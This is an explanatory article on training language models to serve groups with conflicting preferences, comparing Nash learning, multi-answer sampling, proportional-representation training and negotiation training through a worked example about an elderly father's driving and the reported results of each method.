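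Models trained to please the majority gain little from showing more answers. In the driving example, Nash learning from human feedback always produces A. Group 2 still prefers B to a hundred copies of A, so the win rate against B stays at 60 per cent. Cai and Zheng prove that for some populations the guarantee from Nash learning stays arbitrarily close to 50 per cent, however many samples the program draws. Strong steering with a fixed reward has the same problem.

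Cai and Zheng's remedy is to train the model on the game with k+1 players. This preserves variety but weakens the model when it gives only one answer. A model trained to give three answers guarantees a win rate of only 25 per cent if the program shows just one, whereas Nash learning guarantees 50 per cent. Cai and Zheng have not tested the training on language models, and their convergence results for the original game are limited when k is above 1.

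A developer who already knows the groups' ratings can skip this training and choose the set directly. Two independent draws from an even mix of A and B would show each group its favourite 75 per cent of the time, while choosing one of each would do so every time. In either case, somebody has to pick from the set. Users may not want to read nine answers, and a program that picks for them needs the predictions about each user's preferences that showing several answers was meant to avoid.

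### Training for proportional representation

A model can also learn to give each answer roughly as often as people rank it first. Kim and colleagues showed that win rates alone don't determine those shares exactly but do set an upper limit on each. Let u be an answer's lowest win rate against any other answer. The share of people who rank that answer first can't exceed u, because those people would choose it in every comparison. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to its u.

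With noise-free users in the driving example, the calculation is as follows.

| Answer | Lowest win rate (u) | Probability | Share ranking it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell him to stop | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| B: back his choice to drive | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| C: abide by a driving test | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0 |
| D: take no side | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each group's favourite gets 71 per cent of its proportional share, and C gets the rest. With only A and B available, the method would reproduce the 60/40 split. With M answers, no method that uses only win rates can guarantee every favourite more than 2/M of its share in all populations.

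The rule also limits how much a group can gain by exaggerating. No group can raise its favourite above the midpoint between its true share and 100 per cent, and the limit is usually much lower. If group 2 pretended to rank A second, B would rise from 29 to 40 per cent, but C and D would drop to zero. The lie would leave group 2 slightly worse off, because losing C would lower its expected rating from 1.66 to 1.60.

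Proportional training produces answers that are less popular on average. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, ordinary reward maximisation beat a random film 78 per cent of the time but gave some people's favourites no probability. The proportional method beat a random film 60 per cent of the time and gave every favourite at least 49 per cent of its share. A second setting shifts probability towards the majority's choice, so a developer can choose a point between the two methods.

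Kim and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model. On questions about favourite colours, the proportional version won 62 per cent of comparisons with the original model, against 86 per cent for DPO, and gave the least-represented colour only 9 per cent of its share. On more ordinary prompts, where the groups preferred different styles, the win rates were much closer, at 84.0 per cent for the proportional version and 84.8 for DPO, and the lowest ratio of probability to share rose from 0.38 to 0.50. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons and classified the answers for this second test. Training the proportional version takes about as much compute as RLHF and more than DPO.

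A proportional model that shows one answer still picks it at random, so a member of group 1 gets B 29 per cent of the time. The model works better as a source of candidates. Four samples from it include A 89 per cent of the time and B 74 per cent, both more often than four samples from the base model do.

### Training a model to negotiate

A developer can train the model to write better compromises instead of spreading probability over the existing answers that different users favour. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on 1,100 machine-written dilemmas. The training repeats four steps.

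1. The program gives the model and a frozen copy of it opposing roles, such as keeping costs low and making quality as high as possible.
2. The two discuss a dilemma for up to seven rounds, until GPT-4o-mini judges that they have agreed on a concrete plan.
3. The model writes up the agreement, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. A discussion that ends without agreement scores 0.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the turns from high-scoring discussions more likely.

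The score measures "collective agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Training took about 110 hours on one graphics card. Anantaprayoon and colleagues tested the model on 100 new dilemmas and used GPT-5.2 to judge which of two answers better resolved each conflict. The negotiation-trained model won 63.0 per cent of comparisons with its base model, and agreement took 1.64 rounds on average instead of 2.07. A model trained for the same goal without negotiation won only 41.8 per cent against the base model, so training for the goal alone seems to have made it worse at resolving conflicts. Scores on tests of mathematics, science and following instructions hardly changed.

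Several things weaken the result. When the model chose the most likely token at every step of the discussion, the win rate was only 57.1 per cent and varied by about 10 points between runs. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers dropped comparisons where its preference changed. If a third of comparisons were dropped, counting them as draws would lower the win rate from 63 per cent to 59. The researchers also did not test which part of the training helped, so practice on dilemmas may have mattered more than the negotiation itself.

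No people judged the compromises, and neither the reward nor the main test measured whether both sides would accept them. In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The trained model's answer was to guide the client towards confessing voluntarily, with the claim that this ensures the innocent person goes free. The client could refuse, so someone speaking for the prisoner might reject the plan. GPT-5.2 still chose it over the base model's plan for an anonymous disclosure, which it criticised for overpromising.

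If negotiation training does make compromises more common, it would help reranking. Increasing C's probability from 0.001 to 0.10 would raise its chance of appearing in a pool of 16 from 1.6 to 81 per cent. Nobody has tested negotiation training and reranking together in this way.

### When everyone needs the same text

The health service that has to publish a single reply can't use all of these methods.

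| Method | Retraining | One shared text |
|---|---|---|
| Larger or more varied pool | No | Works if the pool contains an acceptable compromise |
| Several answers, each user picks | Only for the k/(k+1) guarantee | Fails, because users pick different answers |
| Proportional training | Yes | Gives a lottery, so one group may get an answer it rates 0 |
| Negotiation training | Yes | Works if the model learns compromises that people accept |

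The easiest first step is to generate varied candidates, including some from prompts that explicitly ask for a compromise, and score them separately for each group. Retraining makes sense if the model still rarely writes anything both groups accept and the same kind of dispute comes up often enough to justify the effort.

The health service could also print A and B side by side. This would be a fifth answer, and people might rate it differently from A or B alone. Group 2 might accept a leaflet that presents the father's choice as one of two reasonable views, or might object to any leaflet that includes the advice to stop driving. The service would have to ask both groups, and a family that reads the leaflet would still have to decide whether the father drives.
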